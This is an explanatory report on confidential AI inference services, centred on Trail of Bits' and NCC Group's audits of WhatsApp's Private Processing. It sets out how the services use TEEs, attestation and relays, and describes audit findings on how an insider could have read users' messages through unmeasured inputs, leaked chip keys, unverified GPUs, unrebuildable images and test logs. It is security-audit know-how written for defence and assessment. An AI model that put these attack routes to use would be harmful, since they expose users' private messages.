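# Independent security audits of confidential AI inference systems

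## What confidential AI inference promises and who can check it

Confidential AI inference runs an AI model on a remote server designed so that the server's operator cannot, if the design works, read what users send to the model or what the model returns. (Inference means using a trained model, as distinct from training it.) Apple, Google and Meta have built such services for their consumer products, and business versions followed in 2026. The Canadian company Cohere announced one in September (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*), and OpenAI began testing one with a small group of business customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

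The usual alternative is a contractual promise of "zero data retention", which many providers offer as a commitment not to keep prompts after answering them. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers get no evidence that the provider's software complies, and cites a recent case. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several inference providers, some of them on requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, then withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-retention offer.

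Confidential inference replaces part of that promise with technical evidence: signatures from chips, hashes of software, and lists of approved versions. A user's device can check some of this evidence automatically, but few users can judge whether the checks are the right ones or whether the approved software is secure. They depend on outsiders who have examined the system, on how much those outsiders could see, and on what they published.

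### Why ordinary encryption does not hide a prompt

Providers have long encrypted stored data, and TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, encrypts a request while it crosses the network. Neither protects the prompt while a model processes it. At that point, as Kerner notes, the prompt sits in the server's memory as plain text. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes inference as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, on the user's input and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The data must be decrypted because these operations need the actual values, and an administrator of the machine, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can then copy them.

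Homomorphic encryption would remove the difficulty, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models in 2025, and it is still slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for confidential inference, puts the research system THOR at about 0.2 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one). On 30 November 2026 the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs the small open model Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data at two tokens per second, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). *OpenPcc* takes five tokens per second as human reading speed, and its prototype produced 88 with a model of about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B on protected hardware. Providers therefore rely on protected hardware for large models and interactive use.

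### What the hardware adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a computation so that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter it. The most relevant form here is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, that runs inside a TEE. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, can read their memory. With AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX technology, the processor encrypts the CVM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, so a hypervisor that copies the memory gets only ciphertext. The TEE also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which could otherwise be used to bypass the encryption.

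The software inside the TEE still processes every prompt unencrypted. If it were written to send prompts to the operator, the hardware protection would not stop it, so isolation is of little use to someone who does not know which software is running. Users also cannot rely on the operator's word that the software is running in a TEE at all. In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, who directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry body, gives the example of a colleague who agrees to run a program inside a TEE and reports that he has done so. Bursell says the colleague's word is worth nothing here, because the reason for using a TEE was that he might not be trustworthy.

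Remote attestation addresses both problems. The hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running and on what kind of chip, and another machine can check this statement remotely. The statement identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash of what the machine has loaded. Changing a single bit changes the hash. The chip signs the statement with its attestation key, a secret key inside the chip, and certificates link that key to the manufacturer.

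Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how attestation works on AMD processors. The chip hashes the memory pages that hold the virtual machine's starting image, along with data about those pages, and puts the result in the attestation report. It derives the key that signs the report from a secret fused into the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. If an operator returned the chip to older firmware with known flaws, the key would change, so the rollback would be detectable.

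Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode in which the GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, produces its own attestation, and closes interfaces through which the host machine could inspect it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the path between processor and GPU slows an 8-billion-parameter model by under 7 per cent and hardly slows a 70-billion-parameter one.

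### One request from start to finish

The *OpenPcc* prototype, which runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, is a convenient example because the paper documents each step. When the server starts, the CVM generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the CVM. Users' devices will use the public key to encrypt data.

Before sending a prompt, a device requests an attestation. The CVM collects reports from the processor and the GPU and forwards them to a verification service run by Intel, which checks them and signs a single token covering both. The device receives this token with the CVM's public key. Other designs don't use an intermediary. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a service from the small vendor sol pbc in which the user's own software checks AMD's signature on the processor's report and compares the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's root certificates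 before it sends any content or login credential.

The device then verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the evidence traces back to a genuine chip, but does not by itself show when the chip produced it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an attacker who had compromised one session could keep presenting its old attestation from a fake server anywhere in the world. The fix was to put a random number from the user's device into each attestation, which ties it to one connection. *OpenPcc* uses a weaker protection in which tokens expire after five minutes, so an old one works only briefly.

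The device then checks the content of the attestation. It confirms that debugging is off and the firmware is acceptable, and compares the measurement with published values. How much these checks achieve depends on the rules in the device's software. The *OpenPcc* client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", which is tolerable in a prototype but a poor choice for a product. The sol pbc software refuses any processor below a minimum firmware level.

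The published values normally come from a transparency log, a public record of the software versions approved to run. Cloudflare keeps the log for the WhatsApp service, and no one can delete entries from it. An operator who wanted to run a version that copies prompts would have to enter its hash in the log, where anyone might notice it, because users' devices would not connect to a version whose hash was missing. The operator can still approve bad software, but the log keeps a lasting record of the approval, which helps only if somebody checks. Sol pbc has no log at this step and instead compiles the accepted values into its open-source application, so changing them requires a visible new release.

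A hash in a log is unreadable, so somebody has to connect it to source code that a person can examine. A reproducible build lets anyone turn the source code into exactly the same binary, and hence the same measurement. Without one, Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue, even a thorough audit of the source leaves a gap, because whoever compiles the program, or an intruder in the build system, can add something during the build. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. If the build is not reproducible, auditors can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, but this is laborious and less conclusive. None of the three industry designs that *OpenPcc* compared using public materials (Apple's, Google's and Anthropic's) allowed a full rebuild.

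Finally, before sending the prompt, the device checks that the public key it received belongs to the attested CVM. Without this check, an attacker in the middle of the connection could pass on a genuine attestation but substitute its own public key. The CVM places its public key in a field of the processor's report, and the signed token contains a hash of that key and a random value. The device recomputes the hash using the key it received and stops if the two hashes differ. If they match, it derives a session key and encrypts the prompt, which only the attested CVM can decrypt. The three checks take about 1.5 milliseconds in total. Obtaining a fresh attestation takes about two seconds, so the prototype reuses each token until it expires.

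The prompt is decrypted inside the CVM and must then travel to the GPU. The driver in the CVM and the GPU set up an encrypted channel across the PCIe bus that connects them, so the host sees only ciphertext there. Protection beyond that point depends on the chip. Meta's paper reports that on the H100, data is unencrypted in the GPU's main memory and on NVLink, which joins several GPUs when a model is too large for one. Meta relies on the chip's packaging and the speed of these connections to make interception hard. *OpenPcc* contradicts this account by describing the H100's memory as encrypted. The safer assumption for a client is that the H100 blocks outside access to its memory without encrypting the contents. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation does encrypt NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

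The CVM encrypts the answer with the session key. Before sending it, the CVM erases the prompt and the model's cached intermediate results, from which an attacker could reconstruct the prompt. Ordinary program code does the erasing. Attestation can confirm that a particular program is running, but only someone who has read the program knows whether it erases anything.

### What an anonymising relay hides

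Encrypting a prompt does not hide the internet address it came from. An operator who knew whose address it was could route that person's requests to a machine the operator had tampered with. Several services therefore use Oblivious HTTP, a standard defined in *RFC 9458*. The user's device encrypts the request for the service's gateway and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the user's address but cannot read the request. It forwards the request without the address to the gateway, which decrypts it. In confidential inference, the contents are still encrypted under a further layer that only the TEE can remove.

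The arrangement fails if the operators of the relay and the gateway combine their information, so separate organisations have to run the two, as http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* stresses. It also does not hide an identity that the user supplies in another way, such as through an ordinary login. The WhatsApp design therefore pairs the relay with anonymous credentials, which prove that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the person.

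### The threat model

A threat model states which attackers a system should withstand and what they can do. Most security work protects the operator, but confidential inference treats the operator as a possible attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who completely controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, as well as the hypervisor. This attacker may have broken in or may be an insider, meaning an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. Their white paper also distinguishes the user, the owner of the model and the company that runs the servers, each of whom treats the other two as potential thieves. In announcing its WhatsApp service, Meta likewise listed malicious or compromised insiders first among its possible attackers, followed by suppliers and by users who target other users.

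Confidential inference promises less than "nobody can read your data". The white paper adopts the Confidential Computing Consortium's standard that access by the operator should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". That standard concerns the cost of an attack, and vendors exclude some attacks from their protection claims altogether. AMD excludes certain side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access. *OpenPcc* excludes side channels and denial of service. The literature is inconsistent on physical attacks. *OTRO* (2026) includes them among the things TEEs protect against, whereas *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* holds that TEEs are not by design secure against them. The second view fits the chip makers' own exclusions better.

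Within this model, the white paper separates systemic risks from introduced risks. Systemic risks lie in the components that any such service depends on. They include a flaw in the processor's memory isolation, a stolen attestation key, hardware altered before delivery, or a break in the underlying cryptography. The builder of a service can watch for announcements and install patches promptly, but cannot repair the chip. Introduced risks come from how a builder combines sound components. The builder may have left debug mode available, opened unnecessary network ports, failed to switch on the GPU's protections, or let an intruder into the build system. An old version with a known vulnerability may also remain on the approved list, which would let an attacker start it again.

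For introduced risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend security reviews and red-team exercises. For systemic risks, they recommend vigilance and patching, plus a standing team of experts to search the components for unknown flaws when models need the strongest protection. Even a careful examination of one company's code reveals little about the processor it runs on, and a flaw in that processor would affect every service that uses it.

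### User data and model weights

The same hardware can protect two different things, and a claim of "confidential computing" may refer to either. A company that has spent heavily on training a model may want to run it in another firm's data centre without handing over the weights. It encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a TEE with the right attestation. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, connects this use with a report by the research organisation RAND. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the report recommends confidential computing at the two highest of its five security levels.

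A confidential inference system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user's prompts. The white paper describes such a design, in which the server company decrypts each prompt on arrival and passes it to the TEE unencrypted. A client should therefore ask where the encryption of the prompt ends and whether the user can verify the software at that point. If the user cannot, the prompts may still be private, but the user has to trust the model owner on this.

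A vendor can protect model weights without keeping its software secret. In the white paper's design, the program inside the TEE is a generic loader that contains no secrets and receives the encrypted weights at run time. The vendor can publish this loader for inspection without revealing the model, so protecting the model is a weak reason to withhold the code that handles users' data.

### Five kinds of outside evaluation

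In a commissioned review, the vendor hires a security firm for a limited period. The reviewers often get source code, internal documents and conversations with the engineers, which is normally the deepest access outsiders have. For the WhatsApp service, NCC Group (2025) examined the architecture, the attestation protocol, the configuration of CVMs and GPUs, the logging and the language model's standing instructions. The vendor agrees the scope, receives the report and usually makes the final decision on publication. Some reports are published in full, and Trail of Bits lists each of its findings on the WhatsApp service with its severity.

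In red-teaming, testers imitate an attack. They start with limited access, such as an ordinary employee's account, and try to reach a set goal, such as reading one user's prompt. The operator pays for the test, whether the team is in-house or hired, and generally keeps the results private. A successful attempt proves that the goal can be reached from that starting point, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the team may have missed a path or run out of time.

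With public inspection, the operator publishes software for anyone to study and offers a bug bounty, a reward for each flaw that a researcher reports. Meta promised to release its CVM images and the source code of certain components on these terms. Researchers are paid only if they find a flaw, and they can study only what the operator releases, which seldom includes the live servers. They report flaws to the operator first, and the public learns of a flaw only if the finder or the operator discloses it. If no flaws are reported, the system may be sound, or few people may have looked.

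Academic researchers don't need the vendor's permission to attack these systems. Universities and research grants pay for the work. The researchers buy the same processors that the services use, attack them in the laboratory, and publish the results, usually after warning the manufacturer. Their work covers systemic risks that most review contracts do not. *πCreds* (2026) notes, for example, that researchers have extracted attestation keys by tapping a machine's memory connection, an attack that makes an attestation worthless and that chip makers exclude from their threat models.

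A compliance report is an auditor's assessment of whether an organisation's controls meet a general standard, such as SOC 2. The organisation pays the auditor, who reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, such as those showing who received access to which system. Customers can often obtain the report under a confidentiality agreement, but the public sees only that it exists. Vendors present these reports alongside other assurances. For example, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers customers agreements that support compliance with US health-privacy law and a choice of region for stored data. These commitments are useful to a hospital or a bank, but they are not evidence of what an administrator can read in a server's memory while the model runs.

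## Trail of Bits' review of WhatsApp's message-summary service

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them and a language model cannot summarise them in encrypted form. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which takes messages, at the user's request, into confidential virtual machines in Meta's data centres. Meta's announcement of 29 April, *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), names summaries and writing suggestions as the first uses. By then Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, had searched the system for ways Meta's staff could read the messages. The firm's report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), describes 28 flaws, eight of them high-severity.

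### The path of a request

The phone first collects an anonymous credential from Meta. Each phone can get only a limited number of credentials a day, and each credential is good for a limited number of requests, so Meta can limit abusive traffic without learning who sent it. The phone then sends its encrypted request to Meta's gateway through an Oblivious HTTP relay, which Fastly, a content-delivery company, operates under contract. The gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, which leaves the credential and an inner encrypted layer that it cannot decrypt.

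Only the orchestrator, a CVM on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, can decrypt that inner layer. The orchestrator passes the messages to the predictor, a CVM with NVIDIA H100 GPUs that runs the language model. Another CVM with an H100 checks the quality of the summary, and the orchestrator returns the result to the phone.

The phone checks only the orchestrator. It closes the connection unless it receives a valid attestation and a Cloudflare-signed proof that the orchestrator's measurement is in the transparency log. The orchestrator makes the corresponding checks on the other CVMs, so the phone receives no direct evidence about the machines that run the models. Meta told the reviewers that it was exploring ways to forward that evidence to the phone.

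The reviewers judged the system against Meta's goals. One goal was that an attempt to break confidentiality must either make the system refuse to work or become publicly discoverable. Malicious code in a CVM does not in itself violate this goal if somebody is likely to find it eventually. Meta also wanted "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker seeking one person's messages would have to try to compromise the entire system.

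### Time, access and exclusions

Six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks on the review from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two of those weeks on the design, reading Meta's documents and questioning its engineers to draw up a threat model. They spent another six on the infrastructure as Meta had deployed it on its internal network, and four on the code of the phone apps, the server applications and the CVM images.

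Meta gave Trail of Bits' consultants all the source code, the documentation, and access to deployed hosts and confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Much of their work was reading code and configuration files. They also started CVMs under hypervisors they had modified, supplied altered configuration disks, and fuzzed the interfaces between host and CVM by sending them large amounts of malformed input.

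Meta then made fixes, and Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days in late April and late May reviewing them. It did not retest the whole system. On 12 August, it confirmed one more partial fix.

Trail of Bits did not test physical attacks. It did not review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's log software, or the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA, and it did not fully analyse the open-source software around the Llama language model. Its threat model also excluded a Fastly or Cloudflare employee who colludes with someone at Meta, an intruder at an app store who gives some users a different version of WhatsApp, and a thief who steals AMD's or NVIDIA's root signing key. Only a contract keeps Fastly and Meta from pooling their records, and Trail of Bits did not examine that contract.

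Hess and colleagues write that they considered Meta insiders with physical access to the servers, but they excluded specialised physical attacks on processors in Meta's data centres. They did not exclude an insider who attacks another processor of the same type away from work and brings the stolen key into Meta's network. Several of the serious findings depend on this kind of attack.

Hess and colleagues found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing on the servers or keep it afterwards. They also confirmed that the app refuses to connect to CVMs that show evidence of tampering. This check provides limited assurance, because the most serious findings concern tampering that would have left no evidence the app could detect.

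### What Meta repaired

The firm rated each finding by severity. A high-severity flaw could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. Informational findings pose no immediate risk. The results after the repairs were as follows.

| Outcome | High | Medium | Low | Informational | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly resolved | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
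| Unresolved | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Some published summaries overstate how much Meta fixed. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, then a few sentences later that it had resolved most of them. Trail of Bits' own blog post is similarly inconsistent. It opens by mentioning vulnerabilities "all of which Meta has patched" but later gives the same 16, 4 and 8 as the table. heise's *Writing Help*, a German news report, more accurately says that Meta fixed most of the critical flaws. The audit report also contradicts itself on one finding, a flaw in how Meta hashes model files (finding 19). Its summary counts the flaw as resolved, but the detailed fix review lists it as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for not fixing it.

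The eight unresolved findings are all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits says Meta deliberately left them alone, though Meta promised later work in several of its replies. The two high-severity findings that Meta only partly fixed matter more to a client. They concern which chips the app accepts and whether outsiders can rebuild the software, and both limit what anyone outside Meta can verify.

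### Unmeasured inputs

Each of the eight high-severity findings could have led the app to accept an attestation with a valid signature and send the user's messages to a system where an insider could read them. In each case, either the attestation left something out or the app failed to check something it could have checked.

Two of the flaws involved data that entered the CVM without being measured. When a CVM starts, the host machine gives it a disk with settings, certificates and log proofs. One file on the disk set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. Some of these variables can make a program load additional code. An engineer with access to the host could have used this file to run their own program inside the CVM with full administrator's rights (finding 13). The program could have recorded every message, and the attestation would still have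 matched the approved software because the disk was not measured.

Meta now permits only a fixed set of environment variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. This fix relies on the CVM to validate what it reads, and the disk remains unmeasured. For the long term, Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta stop passing outside data through environment variables.

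The other unmeasured input was the set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system and may include small programs that it runs at startup. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. A malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device whose program read and wrote the CVM's memory, including the unencrypted messages (finding 17). The consultants demonstrated the flaw by planting a recognisable value in a guest's memory.

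When AMD learned of the problem, it recommended a more privileged layer inside the CVM that would measure such inputs. Meta instead adopted a small bootloader derived from Google's open-source Project Oak and included the expected hash of the tables in the measurement. The bootloader checks the tables it receives against that hash. Hess and colleagues accepted that this resolved the problem and advised Meta to publish the tables as well, so that researchers could see what the hash represents.

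A less severe finding suggests why ordinary tests miss such gaps. Before the CVM starts its main service, it is supposed to check the model weights and standing instructions against the transparency log. The consultants altered a file so that this check would fail. The check failed and printed an error, but the main service started anyway (finding 23). Tests that use only correct files would not reveal this fault. In its blog post, Trail of Bits argues that many of its findings would have been caught by negative testing, in which developers deliberately give a system bad input and confirm that it stops. Meta fixed the fault, and Trail of Bits' tests showed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

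### The chip behind the signature

AMD ties a chip's attestation key to its firmware version so that verifiers can detect a rollback, but WhatsApp's app read the patch level from the body of the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, and never compared it with the level in AMD's certificate for the key (finding 8). Compromised old firmware could therefore have reported an up-to-date patch level. The app now compares the report with the certificate for all four firmware components.

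The effect was worse because attestations had no protection against replay (finding 7). Hess and colleagues explain why this deserved a high rating. Physical attacks on a processor are often unreliable and may attract attention in a working data centre, but an attacker who needs to succeed only once can work in a laboratory for as long as it takes, then use the stolen key on ordinary hardware. Meta's repair adds a random number from the phone to every attestation, so a key captured in an earlier session no longer works by itself. The repair would not stop an attacker who can forge new attestations.

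Such an attacker did not need a laboratory, because researchers had already extracted attestation keys from some AMD processors and published them online. AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. The app accepted any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it (finding 10). An insider could have placed a machine with one of the published keys between the phones and the real service and read the messages as they passed.

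Meta only partly fixed this. It now records each processor's identity when it first enrols a server, so that it can detect later changes. It also publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in a log at Cloudflare. Meta considers the log sufficient protection because outsiders can use it to spot chips whose keys are publicly known to have leaked. The reviewers noted that enrolment on first use does not establish where a chip came from or whether somebody had already tampered with it, and that outsiders cannot check the certificates' integrity. The reviewers have the better argument, because an outsider could compare the log with a list of leaked keys but would not recognise a chip whose key someone had extracted in secret.

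In an appendix, Hess and colleagues recommend stronger protections. Meta would issue its own certificate to each server, and the app would check that the certificate and the attestation identify the same chip. The servers would stand in locked enclosures with numbered, tamper-evident seals. Meta would keep each server's keys only in memory, so opening an enclosure would cut the power and erase them. Outside inspectors would confirm that these measures were in place. The appendix also advises Meta to use fourth-generation or later AMD server processors, because researchers had published cheap voltage attacks on the second and third generations but, at the time, none on the fourth. The firm did not inspect a data centre.

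### The unverified GPUs

The finding about GPUs shows the risk of relying on a report's description of a system. In their overview of the design, Hess and colleagues say that the CVMs running the model collect attestations from the H100s and that the orchestrator verifies them. Seventy-seven pages later, in the last of the 28 findings, they report that the CVMs neither generated nor verified any attestation from the GPUs. They based the overview on Meta's design documents and caution in its introduction that the actual implementation may differ. A client who read only the overview would have thought the service had a protection that it lacked at the time of the review.

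Meta's software switched on the GPUs' confidential mode, but without attestation the CVM could not verify that it was connected to a GPU. A Meta engineer could have attached a device that imitated a protected GPU, recorded the data and passed it on to a real GPU with the protection switched off. The main processor's attestation would have remained valid, since it covers only that processor and its software.

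In the repaired version, the CVM verifies the attestations of the GPUs and the switches between them before it starts the main service. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved but recommended a separate review of GPU attestation once Meta had fully implemented it. Meta had built the reference values into the CVM image and still planned to add a way to update them and a check for revoked values.

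### Software that outsiders cannot rebuild

Meta's standard of eventual discovery depends on outsiders being able to recognise malicious code in a published CVM image. In February 2025 they would have had little chance of doing so, because the images combined public Linux packages with Meta's own compiled programs, and Meta could not reproduce the build. An engineer had compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build system fetched the result from internal storage (finding 18).

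Hess and colleagues describe how a single developer could have replaced that bootloader with a version that checked only a small part of the next program's hash. The altered version would have behaved normally in tests. Meta would have approved the image and entered its measurement in the log, and the developer could then have started a malicious program that passed the weakened check. The reviewers thought such a change was "highly unlikely to ever be discovered", even by Meta's own security engineers.

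After the repairs, Meta builds the programs in the image from version-controlled source code or checks them against version-controlled lists of hashes. It also moved the predictor to vLLM, an open-source system for running language models. These changes make it harder for a single employee to add something to the image without colleagues noticing. They help outsiders much less, because outsiders still cannot rebuild the images and so cannot get full assurance from reading the source code. Trail of Bits therefore recorded the issue as partially resolved. It also advised Meta to publish as much of the source as possible in the meantime, since knowing what a program should do helps researchers.

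Cloudflare keeps several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored and that had few access controls. The app did not check which log a proof came from, so an engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log and used the resulting proof on real users (finding 20). This was another high-severity flaw, and Meta resolved it by restricting the app to trusted logs. Proofs also never expired, so an old image with a known vulnerability could have returned to service (finding 21). Proofs for CVM images now expire after three weeks.

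Finding 19, which Meta left unresolved, concerns the log entries for models and their standing instructions. The hash in each entry covers the contents of the files but not their names. An engineer could rename files so that the CVM mistakes one for another, and the log entry would still match. Meta replied that these files cannot run code on the CVM and that its internal controls make the attack less feasible.

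The reviewers also examined whether Cloudflare could rewrite the log. Its entries are signed and dated, but no entry contains a hash of the one before it. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could show different histories to different researchers, who would have to compare every entry to notice (finding 27). Researchers therefore have to trust Cloudflare to keep the log append-only. Trail of Bits suggested linking the entries cryptographically, for example in a Merkle tree, which lets anyone efficiently check that a newer version of the log still contains the older one. It rated the issue as informational because collusion between the companies was outside the review's scope.

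### Ways to single out a user

The relay and the anonymous credentials are supposed to stop Meta from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. Trail of Bits found three ways Meta could have defeated them, all rated medium severity. The phone fetched the encryption key for the relay protocol from a Meta server that could identify the user. If Meta had given one user a unique key, it could have recognised every request from that user (finding 3). It could have done the same with the key for the anonymous credentials (finding 1), or issued a deliberately faulty credential and watched for its use (finding 2).

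Meta resolved all three. Phones now get the keys through Fastly, which does not know which WhatsApp account is asking, and check Meta's signature on them. The server must also prove that it issued each credential correctly. The system now relies more on Fastly, but anonymity already depended on Fastly and Meta not colluding.

Statistical methods remain possible. User traffic enters Meta's network at roughly 100 edge locations, and a phone normally uses the nearest one. An insider who controlled the routing for one region, and could read the logs on both sides, might match the time a phone collected a credential with the request that followed (finding 4). Meta's other records about its users, such as device type and country code, could narrow the search (finding 6). Meta accepted that there was some risk, said that timing attacks would become difficult as the number of users grew, and planned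 to change how phones fetch credentials. Both findings are rated informational and remain unresolved.

A few unresolved findings concern leaks of content or of clues to it. In certain error cases, the app wrote the CVM's response to a diagnostic log that Meta engineers with the right permissions could read, and Meta kept such records for 30 or 90 days (finding 5). Confidential computing cannot protect text that the phone sends to the operator's logs. Hess and colleagues rated the problem low severity, and Meta pointed to its code reviews and its general efforts to detect unintended logging.

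The length of an encrypted answer is also visible on the network, so a model specially trained to give unusually long answers when a message contains certain words could reveal their presence (finding 16). Finally, the program that splits text into tokens accesses memory locations that depend on the text, and a malicious host monitoring these accesses might reconstruct some of the words (finding 26). The consultants rated this finding informational, but they did not attempt the attack and asked for a separate investigation, so the rating does not show that the risk is small.

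### Implementation or technology

Trail of Bits concluded in its blog post that the findings were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in TEEs. It expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

The findings mostly support the first part. AMD had provided a certificate for checking the patch level, and NVIDIA had provided a way to attest its GPUs, but Meta had not used either. Meta could fix six of the eight serious flaws within months, without new hardware.

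The difficulty comes partly from the technology, because a confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system that was written on the assumption that it could trust the hardware description and the host. The firm notes that the attack surface between host and guest is large, and Hess and colleagues found several flaws there in a few weeks. The review did not test the hardware, since its scope excluded physical attacks and the chip makers' firmware, so it is not evidence that AMD's and NVIDIA's protections are sound. This makes Meta's incomplete repair of finding 10 important, because it leaves the service exposed to anyone who can extract a key from a suitable AMD chip.

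### When the report became public

CyberInsider gives the date of public disclosure as 7 April 2026, when Trail of Bits published a blog post calling the audit "now-public". The report had already been available for more than seven months. It is dated 26 August 2025, and a contribution by le-miorcec (2025) added it to the firm's public repository the next day. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on the same service, is dated 27 August. The heise article links to both reports and treats them as newly published, so heise did not need early access to either.

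The vulnerabilities that made headlines in April 2026 date from February 2025, and Trail of Bits had completed its main fix reviews by the end of May 2025. The firm warns that copies of its reports on other websites may have been altered. CyberInsider hosts one such copy, but the firm's own page for the review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists the same 28 findings with the same severities.

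### The service since the review

Hess and colleagues examined a system that was still under development. They urged Meta to commission further reviews covering side channels, GPU attestation and attacks from the host on the CVM. No later outside review of the service appears to be public.

Meta describes several changes in its white paper, which it revised in March and October 2026. Each CVM now checks the GPU's attestation against NVIDIA's reference values at startup and shuts down if they do not match. The app accepts an orchestrator only if the proof comes from the orchestrator's own log, a stricter rule than the one the reviewers had seen. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and a CVM must present a current copy. These are Meta's own descriptions, and the GPU finding showed how far its design documents could differ from the running system.

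In the white paper, the log is still a simple list without a Merkle tree, and the GPU is still the H100.

Outside access to the software is more limited than the 2025 design suggested. Under that design, Meta was to publish CVM images widely and share models and standing instructions with outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The October 2026 paper offers the images to "eligible researchers" and says Meta maintains the models and instructions internally. The reviewers had also asked for a fixed limit on the delay between a log entry and the release of the image, and for an outside firm to vouch for the changes whenever Meta had to exceed that limit. Meta's paper allows a delay, typically of up to 90 days, when an image contains security fixes that are still confidential. During that time, phones may be sending messages to software that outside researchers cannot yet inspect.

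The applications now also run in containers, separate packages that the CVM loads after it starts. Trail of Bits commented on a proposal for this in 2025 but did not review any code. It warned that a malicious application that broke out of its container could make the CVM issue false attestations about the packages it was running, and advised that the CVM should refuse any package without a valid log proof. The white paper describes such a check, as well as a channel through which the host sends files to the CVM while it runs, such as new lists of withdrawn software. According to the paper, software inside the CVM validates each file before accepting it. The thoroughness of these checks matters because the environment-variable flaw arose when the CVM used a file from the host without validating it.

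Private Processing can now also search the web for a user, a function that Trail of Bits did not consider in February 2025. The report remains good evidence about the summary service at that time and the repairs that Trail of Bits inspected. For functions and code added since, a client must rely on Meta's description and whatever independent researchers have been able to examine.

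## NCC Group's review of the same service, and where the two reviews disagree

Meta hired a second firm, the British security company NCC Group, to examine the summary service at almost the same time. NCC Group began in late January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on the work during the first half of the year, nearly twice the 12 engineer-weeks of Trail of Bits' main review. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report 21 findings, with three rated medium, 14 low and four informational. They rated none high, whereas Trail of Bits rated eight of its 28 findings high. Since the client and the system were the same, most of the difference must come from how each firm worked and how it rates its findings.

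### Scope and method

NCC drew on its cryptography, hardware and AI teams. They mostly read Meta's source code as it stood at the start of the review, and did some testing on systems running in development environments. Trail of Bits relied more on experiments, such as starting CVMs under hypervisors it had modified.

The two reviews had overlapping but different scopes. NCC examined the filter that decides which log lines may leave a CVM, and the containers that Meta was adding inside the CVMs. Trail of Bits excluded the code for both from its review. NCC also considered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in ordinary text, while Trail of Bits' threat model excluded it. NCC did not look closely at whether an insider could slip code into Meta's build system, an area where Trail of Bits made one of its high-severity findings.

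NCC excluded the services and internal procedures of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and NVIDIA, including how those companies manage their keys. It also excluded the many public and private software libraries that Meta's code depends on. Bakos Lang and colleagues call the work a best-effort review and say that even with more time it could not have been exhaustive.

After retests in April, NCC counted 16 findings as fixed and one, rated low, as not fixed. It listed the other four as "risk accepted", meaning that Meta had acknowledged the problem and decided to tolerate it. Trail of Bits has no such category. Both firms reported that the length of encrypted messages reveals something about their contents, and Meta gave them almost the same reply, but NCC recorded the finding as "risk accepted" and Trail of Bits recorded it as unresolved.

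### Verdicts on Meta's seven assurances

Meta asked NCC to judge the service against seven assurances. For the assurance on user control, NCC read the Android and iOS code and confirmed that the app sends messages to be summarized only when the user asks for a summary. The app sends the text of each message with the sender's display name, and NCC suggested disguising the senders as an additional precaution.

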